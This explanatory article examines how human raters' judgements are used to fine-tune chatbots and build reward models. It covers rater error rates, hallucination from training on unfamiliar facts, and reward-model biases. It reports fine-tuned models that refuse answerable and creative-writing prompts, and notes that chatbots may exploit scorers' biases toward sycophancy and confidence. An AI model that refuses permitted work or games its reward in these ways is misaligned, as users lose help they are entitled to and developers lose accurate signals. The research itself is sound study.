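The crowdworkers thought the assertive texts were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, but the researchers found the reverse. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Even if every one of the crowdworkers' marks was right, they caught at most about 21% of the factual errors in the ordinary texts and 9% of those in the assertive ones. They would then have approved at least 79% of the false ordinary texts and 91% of the false assertive ones, far above the level at which a majority vote starts to make things worse.

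Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may sound more assured. Complexity had a weaker correlation with quality, 0.53, and made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

The models date from 2023, and newer ones make different mistakes. The researchers acted as the experts while knowing their own hypothesis, and acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. They also suggest that trained and well-rewarded raters might do better than a crowd.

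### Medical answers and expert checkers

Medical training did not help in the most direct recent test. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, collected 541 responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases from Gemma 3, Qwen3 and from GPT-4.1, which was told to insert an error. Medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers checked the responses section by section, and GPT-5 then checked them too. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers reviewed the sections where these judgements conflicted.

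A typical first-round annotator caught only 21% of the errors that the medical reviewers confirmed, and 20% of those that the fact-checkers confirmed. But the medical reviewers upheld 87% of the errors that annotators reported, and the fact-checkers upheld 75%. Students, AI researchers and medical professionals all caught few of the errors, and the professionals caught the smallest share. One possible reason is that the study asked the students and AI researchers to find at least one source, while the professionals could rely on what they knew.

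With annotators like these, a majority vote would be a mistake. If three people each independently missed 79% of errors, their majority vote would miss about 89%. If a single report triggered a second check, the same three people would catch about half of the errors, and few of the second checks would be unnecessary.

Judging a whole response at once hid errors even more. When a response had one or two sections and every section contained an error, raters most often rated the whole response fully accurate. A developer who collects one "correct" or "incorrect" label per answer is collecting this kind of judgement.

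The 21% figure could be too low or too high. Reviewers sometimes counted missing information or bad citations as errors, which the first-round instructions did not ask for, so the annotators' true error rate may be lower. But the reviewers looked almost entirely at disputed sections, so an error that every annotator and GPT-5 missed would usually have counted as correct. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they disagreed 19% of the time.

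Experts did better in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, though they were checking the system's ratings rather than factual answers. They caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. That means they approved 90% of correct outputs and 56% of wrong ones, a gap of 0.34. The experts changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, so they often noticed an error but left their rating unchanged.

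### Help from another model

GPT-5 caught 71% of the medical errors by the medical reviewers' standard and 80% by the fact-checkers', far more than a typical annotator did, and 90% of its reports were upheld. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5, because its own reports had helped decide which sections the reviewers saw. In fresh runs it caught about 67% and 74% by the same standards. It also missed some errors that people found, so a developer gains from using both GPT-5 and people.

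The gain depends on what the raters see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from the company's chatbot. Individual raters judged 75.1% of them correctly, and an AI checker that could search the web judged 87.7% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Giving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

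The researchers then showed raters different parts of the checker's work on these difficult sentences. Raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence improved from 71% to 79% where the checker was right, and did no worse where it was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict reached 86% where it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Combining the checker with evidence-assisted raters gave the best overall result, 91.3%.

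With practice, single raters working alone improved to 82.7% in a later round, and even this benefit from the evidence disappeared. Showing them everything, including the checker's confidence, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74% to 70%. The sentences came from late 2023 and early 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well raters would cope with newer models' errors.

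Other studies have also found that AI help can make people more accurate but introduce new errors. In *CANDY* (2025), a study of fact-checking in Chinese, people at four levels of education scored between 58% and 73% on one set of claims when working alone, and between 79% and 85% with help from a language model. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A rater who sees an AI verdict on a chatbot's answer could be misled in the same way, and three raters who see the same wrong verdict are no longer independent.

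### When the model knows more than the rater

Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones can be harder to catch. Gupta and Joshi describe an automatic checker that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. If human raters rejected wrong answers at the same rates and approved 95% of correct ones, the reward gap would fall from 0.63 for weak models to 0.12 for strong ones.

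*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people without specialist training. On questions from eight datasets, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of the people 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, or roughly three in ten of the model's mistakes. The model's confidence did not reliably indicate which questions these were, and sending selected questions to people raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, which the study could not distinguish from chance. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped them mainly when the model was already right.

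Raters can still add information the model lacks, most clearly when they have a reliable document. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared chatbot answers with verified answers and supporting evidence, and they agreed with each other with a kappa between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. A rater with the town's records could correct a far more capable model about the Alder Street bridge.

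Without such a document, raters mostly judge how plausible an answer sounds, so their labels can favour the wrong one. If raters approve a popular misconception 80% of the time and the surprising truth 50% of the time, the gap on that question is −0.30.

Suppose raters can determine the right answer to one question in five and always label those answers correctly, but approve true and false answers equally often on the other four. True answers then earn 0.20 more reward on average than false ones. If raters instead judge answers to the other four questions by tone, approving 70% of confident answers and 50% of hesitant ones, a confident tone adds 0.20 to the reward on those questions, or 0.16 overall. That is almost as much as being right adds, and a chatbot can sound confident about facts it has never seen.

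A "can't tell" option would help if raters used it honestly. The developer could leave the unsettled questions out of training, which would remove the reward for confidence and restore a gap of 1 on the remaining questions. But the chatbot would then get no correction on four-fifths of the questions, including any it got wrong on subjects the raters did not understand.

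## Fine-tuning on answers labelled correct

The simplest way to train a chatbot on raters' judgements is supervised fine-tuning on the answers they approved, along with answers that people wrote. The model learns to reproduce these answers whether or not it had any basis for them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that training on true answers can therefore make a chatbot hallucinate more. Most experiments since then support a qualified version of his claim, although an earlier OpenAI result appeared to show the opposite.

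### The supervised loss

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. In supervised fine-tuning, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the supplied answer:

loss = −ln P(supplied answer | question)

The loss is zero if the model is certain to give the answer labelled correct, and it grows without limit as the probability of that answer approaches zero. Because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, the loss is a sum with one term per token. Developers usually include only the answer's tokens in this sum, not the question's.

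In the bridge example, the model gives the correct date, March 12, with probability 0.3, so the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. To see what training does to the other answers, treat the three replies as options that each have a score z. The model converts scores into probabilities with the formula

P(i) = e^z(i) / (sum of e^z over all the options)

The loss falls fastest if training raises the supplied answer's score in proportion to 1 − P and lowers each other answer's score in proportion to that answer's P. The table lists these amounts as pushes.

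| Answer | Probability before | Push on the score | Probability after one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 12 | 0.3 | +0.7 | 0.59 |
| March 21 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.32 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.09 |

The last column adds each push to the score in full. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes parameters that also affect many other questions. "I don't know" loses probability even though it isn't false, because the loss penalises every answer except the supplied one.

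The push on the supplied answer is 1 − P, where P is the model's probability of giving that answer, so the push is strongest when the model was least likely to give it. If the model gave March 12 with probability 0.95, the push would be 0.05. At a probability of 0.01, it would be 0.99.

Suppose a second invented bridge, on Mill Lane, opened on July 8, and no document in the pretraining text mentions it. The model replies "I don't know" 80% of the time when asked for the date and otherwise picks one of 365 dates at random, which gives July 8 a probability of about 0.0005. Fine-tuning on the correct date pushes July 8 up by 0.9995, "I don't know" down by 0.8, and the other 364 dates down by a combined 0.2. Most of the downward push therefore falls on "I don't know", the only reply that reflected the model's lack of information about the date.

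In this example, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to choose July 8, which helps with a single bridge. It also makes the model more likely to give a date instead of "I don't know", which could carry over to every bridge it has never read about.

### Schulman and Goldberg's argument

Schulman made his case in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, which the news site The Decoder summarised. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, expanded it into an essay the same month. The argument has five premises:

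1. A language model gets nearly all its facts from pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly changes how it uses them.
2. If the model knows the answer to a training question, imitating that answer strengthens the habit of reporting what it knows.
3. If the model doesn't know the answer, imitating it strengthens the habit of answering without knowledge.
4. The people who write or approve the answers can't see which of these is happening.
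5. Habits from fine-tuning carry over to new questions.

A large set of true answers will therefore teach the model to make up some answers. In Schulman's examples, training on the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches a model to report the genre of *Star Wars* if its earlier training data covered the film, but training on the answer "Solo" teaches it to produce a plausible title if that data didn't cover the Han Solo spin-off.

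OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives some support to the premise about pretraining. It described InstructGPT's later training as mostly unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since that training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Some readers of Goldberg's essay objected that fine-tuning can adjust every parameter in the model, so it should be able to store the title "Solo" just as pretraining would. Another reader replied that training a model on the populations of some countries doesn't teach it the populations of the others. Goldberg had already acknowledged that fine-tuning could make a model memorise answers. He considered this harmless but not very useful, because a developer wants the model to handle questions outside the training set.

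Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds", but only part of it does. If every training answer to a question about an opening date is a date, the loss is lowest when the model never outputs "I don't know", whether or not it has learned the date. But that doesn't prove that fine-tuning adds hallucinations, because a pretrained model may already give a date for nearly every such question, even when it hasn't learned the right one. Experiments are needed to measure how far this behaviour spreads to other questions and how much worse it makes the model.

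Adding some examples of "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem. Suppose raters write it for the 10% of questions they can't answer, and those questions have nothing visible in common. The loss is then lowest when the model declines 10% of the time, whether or not it could answer the question. Raters could in principle include in each question every fact the answer needs, but few real questions come with that much context.

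Schulman thought that supervised fine-tuning could teach a model how to express doubt, but that reinforcement learning was needed to teach it when. Learning when requires the model to have some internal sign of whether it knows an answer, which he believed was true at least for simple questions. Goldberg reached the same conclusion by arguing that invented answers would earn bad scores in the long run. His argument depends on the scores being right, but the crowdworkers in Hosking's study missed most of the factual errors.

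Schulman and Goldberg also warned against training one model on another's answers. Schulman predicted that a small open model trained to imitate ChatGPT would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT's answers would include many facts that the smaller model hadn't learned. Goldberg added that it might learn to decline questions it could answer, because ChatGPT had declined them.

### InstructGPT's supervised model

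The best-known evidence against the argument comes from InstructGPT, a project Schulman worked on. In the results OpenAI published in January 2022, GPT-3 made up information 41.4% of the time, the supervised model 7.8% and the reinforcement-trained model 17.2%. The paper gives 21% for the reinforcement-trained model. By these figures, supervised fine-tuning reduced hallucination by about four-fifths, and the reinforcement-trained model hallucinated more than the supervised one. A commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed this out and said the argument would be unconvincing until someone explained the discrepancy.

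Much of the explanation is that Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination only on tasks such as summarising, where the user supplies the text. The rater who writes an example summary and the chatbot that imitates it both have the article, so a good summary contains no fact that the chatbot lacks. Goldberg limited his argument to questions that the model has to answer from memory, and he considered supervised training very effective for tasks based on a supplied text. The InstructGPT figures refute the broad claim that supervised fine-tuning causes hallucination, but they don't show whether imitating facts the model doesn't know causes it.

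The figures also combine three sizes of model, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The paper's appendix plots hallucination separately for each size, and another commenter read the graph as showing a small advantage for the supervised model, and only at 175 billion. That reading is hard to reconcile with the averages. If the three sizes counted equally and the other two showed no difference, an average gap of 9.4 points would require a gap of about 28 points at the largest size. The supervised advantage was probably either larger than the commenter thought or not confined to one size.

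The models being compared also had different supervised training, so part of the difference in hallucination could come from that rather than from reinforcement learning. Ouyang's team trained the supervised models for 16 passes over the demonstrations. For the reinforcement learning models, they started again from GPT-3 and made only two passes over the demonstrations, with some pretraining text mixed in, before reinforcement learning began.

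The same paper reports results by model size on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The models answered from memory. An automatic grader judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative, since "I have no comment" counts as true but gives the user no information.

| Model size | Supervised: true | Supervised: true and informative | InstructGPT: true | InstructGPT: true and informative |
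| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion | 32.4% | 26.7% | 29.7% | 28.5% |
| 6 billion | 43.6% | 25.3% | 47.6% | 46.4% |
| 175 billion | 51.5% | 27.1% | 71.2% | 68.9% |

The larger supervised models gave more true answers, but almost all of the increase came from uninformative ones. At 175 billion parameters, 24% of the supervised model's answers were true but uninformative, compared with about 2% of InstructGPT's. This is only weak evidence for Schulman and Goldberg's view, because Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic grader overstated the gains from reinforcement learning, and human graders found only small improvements over GPT-3. Many of the questions also test whether a model repeats a popular myth, which is a different failure from inventing a fact that was missing from its training data.

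### Controlled experiments on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument more directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked a pretrained model each factual question several times and sorted the facts by how reliably it got them right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of question-and-answer pairs, varying the share of facts the model hadn't known. All the training answers were meant to be true.

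The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As they learned the unknown facts, they became more likely to hallucinate on other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of this damage, because by then the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Facts that the model got right only some of the time were more useful as training examples than facts it always got right.

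The length of training therefore matters. InstructGPT's supervised models predicted held-out demonstrations best after one pass through the training data, but Ouyang's team trained them for 16 passes because longer training improved human preference ratings. A developer who uses those ratings to decide when to stop may train long enough for the model to absorb unfamiliar facts.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tended to resemble the answers attached to the unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. When they changed those training answers to "I don't know", the model gave that reply to new unfamiliar questions too. This fits the Mill Lane example. The model can't work out July 8 from anything it has read, so it learns from the example what kind of answer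 to give when it doesn't know. The finding also suggests a remedy that needs no reinforcement learning, provided the developer can identify the unfamiliar questions.

Lin, Gao and colleagues found in *FLAME* that training a model on more factual answers doesn't necessarily make it more factual. In a pilot experiment, they trained one copy of a model on its own biographies and another on biographies written with the help of retrieved documents. The biographies written with retrieval were more accurate, but the copy trained on them was less accurate than the other.

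FLAME sorts prompts by whether they require factual answers, such as a question about the Commodore 64 computer, rather than one about how a child would feel after falling on its face. The supervised stage replaces the human answers to factual prompts with ones the pretrained model wrote itself, and keeps the human answers to the rest. The idea is that a model's own answers will mostly stay within its knowledge. The full method then adds a stage of training on preferences between answers.

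Another explanation for the damage is that fine-tuning disturbs facts the model already has. Kaplan and colleagues (2026) argue for this and reduce the problem by limiting how far training can alter those facts. The two explanations are compatible, but the first suggests changing the training answers, while this one suggests changing how the model learns from them.

### Probing what the base model can recall

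The experiments so far leave a practical problem. Real training answers are long and contain both familiar and unfamiliar facts, so sorting whole questions into known and unknown is too crude. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, sorted individual claims instead. They took 3,468 English prompts and human-written answers from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection, and used them to fine-tune Qwen 3 4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

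1. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits each human answer into single claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions or details already given in the prompt.
2. For each remaining claim, GPT-5-mini writes five questions that should elicit it.
3. The base model, fresh from pretraining, answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
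5. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one.
6. GPT-5-mini rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed this test, but the Alder Street date probably wouldn't. If the base model gives March 12 with probability 0.3 and March 21 with probability 0.6 on every attempt, a question asked twice has a 1 − 0.4², or 84%, chance of producing at least one contradicting answer. The chance that no more than two of the five questions do so is about 3%. Recall Rewrite would therefore almost always delete the date, even though it is true and the model sometimes gets it right.

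The researchers fine-tuned the base model on the original answers and on several rewritten versions, then asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people. An automatic system split the biographies into claims and checked them against each person's Wikipedia page. The counts of unsupported claims below are derived from the other figures.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
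| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own answers (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Own answers with unsupported claims removed (Evidence Rewrite) | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Human answers with low-probability claims removed (UNIT) | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Human answers with unrecalled claims removed (Recall Rewrite) | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

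Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but the model it produced refused to write half the biographies and gave about half as many supported claims in total as the ordinary model. In the biographies that each model did write, supported claims averaged about 10 for both, while unsupported claims fell from about 18 to 8. Becker and colleagues found that almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model hallucinated, so some of that improvement comes from leaving out the hardest people.

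UNIT (Wu and colleagues, 2025) looks better for a developer who wants to keep the information. It removes claims that the base model gives a low probability, without asking any questions. On these biographies, it eliminated almost a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. But it did little to make the model decline when the model knew nothing, and the biographies still contained more unsupported claims than supported ones.

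FLAME's supervised stage did no better than ordinary fine-tuning here. A base model's own answers include its hallucinations, so training on them instead of human answers can replace facts that are new to the model with familiar-sounding false claims.

The same team tested the argument more closely in another experiment. They used the same prompts each time, with 1,777 answered and 302 refused, and varied only the mixture of known and unknown claims in the answers. With only known claims, 51.8% of the resulting model's biographical claims had support, and it refused 214 of the 500 requests. With equal numbers of known and unknown claims, 39.5% had support and the model refused 13 requests. With only unknown claims, the figures were 39.1% and 4.

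All three models had trained on the same number of refusals, so the refusals alone can't explain why one declined so much more often. The likely reason is that the answers in only one training set consistently used facts the model knew. In the other two, the model also had to produce facts it didn't know, which blurred the difference between questions to answer and questions to decline. This is close to what Schulman and Goldberg predicted. However, the answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the all-known set and 12.6 in the all-unknown set, and the team ran this test on only one base model.

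Their other results suggest that the effect is not limited to Qwen. With OLMo 3 7B, an openly documented model, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 37.3% to 47.3%, but refusals rose from 3 to 120. Fine-tuning Qwen on the much larger Tülu 3 collection didn't remove the problem either, with only 34.4% of claims supported. Across the versions that OLMo's developers released from successive training stages, the supported share rose from 30.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 51.8% after preference training and reinforcement learning, while refusals rose from 9 to 229.

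The extra caution applies to answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones. In one test, the researchers mixed ordinary questions with an equal number of questions about things that don't exist. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model declined 51% of the unanswerable questions and about 24% of the answerable ones (calculated from the reported precision). After Recall Rewrite, these figures were 79% and 47%. Overall accuracy at telling the two kinds apart rose only from 63.3% to 65.9%. The Recall Rewrite model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions. Most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing, which required few facts.

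A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it when asked these questions. Becker and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Calderon and colleagues, who found that failure to recall facts limits accuracy more than failure to store them. A filter based on recall may therefore discard facts that the model could learn to retrieve with a little more training, like the half-known facts that Gekhman's team found so useful.

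### When the approved answer is false

Everything so far has assumed that the training answers are true. The loss does not distinguish true answers from false ones, so if raters approve March 21, training pushes that date's logit up by 0.4 and the correct date's logit down by 0.3. One full step would raise the probability of the wrong date from 0.6 to 0.74 and lower that of the right one from 0.3 to 0.18. The model had some knowledge of the right date, and training suppressed it. Schulman made the related point in his talk that incorrect training answers can cause a model to withhold information it has.

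Occasional false approvals do less harm if raters still approve true answers more often. Suppose the chatbot answers the Alder Street question 1,000 times, and raters approve 95% of the correct dates and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 285 answers with the correct date, March 12, and 240 with the wrong one, March 21. They don't approve "I don't know" because it isn't a correct date. A model that learned to match these 525 approved answers exactly would never decline to answer, and would give the correct date 54% of the time and the wrong one 46%.

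Repeating the process improves the result, because each round multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. The probability of the correct date would be 74% after a second round and 87% after a third. But this assumes that raters judge March 21 independently each time they see it. If they all consult the misprinted page and approve that date every time, the ratio shrinks with each round and the correct date slowly disappears.

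Even perfect raters can approve answers that teach a model to guess. If a model is asked 10,000 questions about dates it has never seen, and makes four guesses at each from 365 possible dates, about 110 of the 40,000 guesses will be right by luck. Raters with the right documents will mark those guesses "correct", and because the label shows only that the date was right, fine-tuning on them will reward guessing.

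FLAME and Evidence Rewrite both start from the base model's own answers, but Evidence Rewrite removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. In Becker's results, a version of Evidence Rewrite without its answer-lengthening step raised the supported share of biographical claims from FLAME's 34.0% to 37.8%, and of claims on a wider range of subjects from 73.0% to 79.2%. Removing false claims probably helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because GPT-4o-mini also rewrote the filtered answers and the resulting model made only about half as many supported claims in its biographies as FLAME's did.

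### Choosing answers to train on

A developer can begin by separating prompts that require remembered facts from those that don't. Human-written summaries, translations and stories are comparatively safe to imitate, as InstructGPT's supervised model suggests. For factual questions, the developer needs to check both that the answer is true and that the model has learned it, because the model may not have learned a true answer and can confidently recall a false one. Recall Rewrite doesn't catch a misprint that both the rater and the model have learned.

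Strict approval makes more sense for fine-tuning on true answers than for most other uses of labels. With the error rates used earlier, requiring three independent raters to approve every answer would cut the share of false answers in the training set from about 15% to 3%. The developer would lose about one in seven true answers, but supervised fine-tuning can work with a fairly small set, as it did for InstructGPT. Keeping the raters' judgements independent is difficult, so raters should check different documents where they can.

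The easiest way to check whether the base model knows an answer is to ask it the same question several times. Keeping a question only if at least two of four attempts are right would leave, on average, fewer than one of the 10,000 questions that the model could only guess at. It would keep 99.6% of questions that the model gets right nine times in ten, but only 35% of those it gets right three times in ten. A looser rule would keep more of the facts that the model partly knows, but also more lucky guesses. Rewording the question each time gives a better test than repeating it, since a model may respond to a cue in the phrasing.

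Long answers need this treatment for each claim, which takes a lot of computation. Recall Rewrite needs ten answers from the base model for every factual claim, plus a stronger model to write the questions and judge the replies. The developer has to repeat the probing for each new base model, because models may differ in which facts they have learned. Becker and colleagues consider the method more useful for diagnosis than for preparing very large training sets. UNIT's probability filter needs much less computation, and on their biographies it kept nearly all the supported claims.

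True answers that fail the knowledge check still have uses. Becker and colleagues recommend adding new facts through further pretraining or document retrieval, because a model needs extensive evidence to learn a fact reliably and fine-tuning sets are small. The developer can also keep the original answer and add the town's record of the bridge opening to the prompt, which trains the model to answer from a document. If there is no document, the developer can replace the answer with "I don't know", as Kang's team did, but too many replacements can make the model decline questions it could have answered.

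## Building a scorer from the judgements

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer the chatbot writes, and the chatbot writes far more answers than people can read. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small training run with 100 updates, each using three questions and 16 answers to each question. That makes 4,800 answers, or 24,000 sentences if each answer has five sentences. A rater who spent two minutes on each sentence would need 800 hours. Raters couldn't do the work in advance, because each update changes what the chatbot writes next. Developers therefore use a scorer, a program that assigns the rewards. Some scorers are reward models, which predict what a rater would say about an answer. Others check the answer against, for example, a document or a software test.

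Training a reward model is supervised learning, even though the developer will later use the model for reinforcement learning. Each training example consists of a question, one or more answers and a rater's label, and the model learns to reproduce the label. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace the part that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single score.

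### Learning from marks and from comparisons

If raters marked answers "correct" or "incorrect", the reward model is a classifier. It converts its score s into a probability that a rater would approve the answer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If p is the predicted chance that the rater approves the answer, the loss is −ln p when the rater marks it correct and −ln (1 − p) when the rater marks it incorrect. Suppose the classifier gives "March 21" a score of 0.4 as the opening date of the Alder Street bridge, so p is 0.60. A rater who has seen the town's records marks it incorrect. The loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.91, and training lowers the score in proportion to p. A step of size p would lower the score from 0.4 to −0.2 and p from 0.60 to 0.45.

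With enough labels, p approaches the share of raters who approve that sort of answer. In the earlier example, raters approve 95% of true answers and 40% of false ones, so even a classifier that could tell the two apart perfectly would give false answers a probability of 0.40. A classifier that couldn't tell them apart would give every answer the average approval rate, about 0.79, and the chatbot would learn nothing from it.

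For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and predicts the rater's choice from the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

loss = ln(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the rater prefers A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Suppose the four-claim description of the bridge, with its wrong date, scores 2, and the shorter description, which is entirely true, scores 1. The model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will choose the longer one. If the rater does, the loss is 0.31. If the rater notices the wrong date and chooses the shorter one, the loss is 1.31, and training lowers the longer answer's score and raises the shorter one's, each by an amount proportional to 0.73. If each score moved by the full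 0.73, the scores would become 1.27 and 1.73, and the model would predict a 61% chance that a rater chooses the shorter answer.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions. A Bradley–Terry score therefore has no threshold that separates true answers from false ones. Raters would nearly always choose "March 21" over "February 30", so the model learns to give "March 21" a much higher score, although both are false. If every answer a chatbot writes to a question is wrong, the most plausible one still gets the highest reward.

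### What a reward model learns about facts

A reward model gets its facts from its pretraining text and the labels. If a bridge appears in neither, all 365 dates look equally plausible to the model, so the score depends on features it can detect, such as the answer's length and tone.

Fan's team suspects that a language model acting as judge often lacks the same facts the chatbot lacks. In their examples, GPT-4o-mini accepted the false claims that the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York, is 11777 (it is 11779) and that Ella Fitzgerald's mother was called Height Fitzgerald.

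Reward models also reproduce raters' mistakes. Suppose raters choose the true answer over the false one 60% of the time when the tone is the same, and the confident answer over the hesitant one 70% of the time when the facts are the same. To match these choices, a Bradley–Terry model must score the true answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the confident answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the two effects are additive, a model that fits the raters' choices well will score a confident false answer 0.44 higher than a hesitant true one.

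In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for such biases. For length, they used school mathematics problems, because a solution can be made longer without becoming wrong. Each problem had a wrong solution averaging 184 words, a right one averaging 171, and a padded version of the right one averaging 477. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but it usually picked the right solution when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards long answers.

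All five models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". When the researchers added such a phrase to the right answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Such a scorer would make it harder for a developer to train a chatbot to admit doubt.

Fein's team reduced the length and hedging biases by finding the direction for each one in a model's internal activations and removing it. This had little effect on general accuracy. The method did not work well on sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a paper from the same year, warns that correcting only for length can lead a chatbot to exploit other biases instead, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence.

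### Testing a reward model on held-out facts

A developer can test whether a reward model detects false statements by using pairs that differ only in a fact, such as two copies of the bridge description with different dates. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't isolate this ability, because the better answer is often also longer or clearer. The developer must keep every answer about that bridge out of the training set, or the model may have memorized the label. As with gold questions, a precise estimate takes hundreds of pairs.

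In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) built such pairs from answers of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted false facts into one copy and similar true facts at the same places in the other. A Skywork reward model handled long answers well but was better at detecting errors near the end. GPT-4o, as a judge, became less accurate as answers grew longer and did worst on errors in the middle.

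Pairs like these are also useful for training. Ye and colleagues found that training on pairs of summaries that shared most of their wording improved factual consistency more than training on dissimilar pairs, provided the labels were accurate enough.

The most widely reported figures come from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Its factuality section has 475 prompts, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so random choice would score 25%. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later tested other models on the same section, setting aside 100 prompts to develop written guidance for the judge.

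| Scorer | Accurate answer ranked first |
| --- | --- |
| LMUnit 72B, a language model trained to judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, a reward model | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with written guidance | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 as a judge | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash without guidance | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with written guidance | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-8B without guidance | 52.2% |

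The guidance describes how to compare answers and what to prioritise. It raised DeepSeek's score by 15 points without supplying the facts behind each question, so many of the model's mistakes probably came from how it judged answers rather than from missing knowledge. Some of the gain could come from fitting the guidance to this test.

These percentages may overstate how well the scorers would catch a chatbot's own mistakes. Some of the inaccurate answers come from models that Malik's team had told to make subtle errors. Two language models classified the answers as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers only spot-checked the results, so a false claim that both models treated as true would count as the right answer.

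The Skywork figure needs particular caution. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for wrong labels in seven tests, including RewardBench 2, by finding items on which stronger models disagreed with the official answer. The Skywork model agreed with the wrong label on 78% of the mislabelled items, compared with 38% for similar models. The Skywork model may have seen test items during training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such tests. Land and Bikel also found that reward models as a group did relatively better on preference tests than on multiple-choice mathematics.

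A high score doesn't guarantee a good result in training either. Malik's team found that a chatbot can turn out significantly worse when its reward model is built from a different family of language models.

### Reference answers, software tests and proofs

A developer can check the answer itself instead of predicting approval. For questions with one short answer, such as a date, a name or a sum, a program can compare the chatbot's reply with a reference answer. This makes good use of a rater's time, because once a rater has looked up the Alder Street bridge and written "March 12", the program can score every later attempt at that question.

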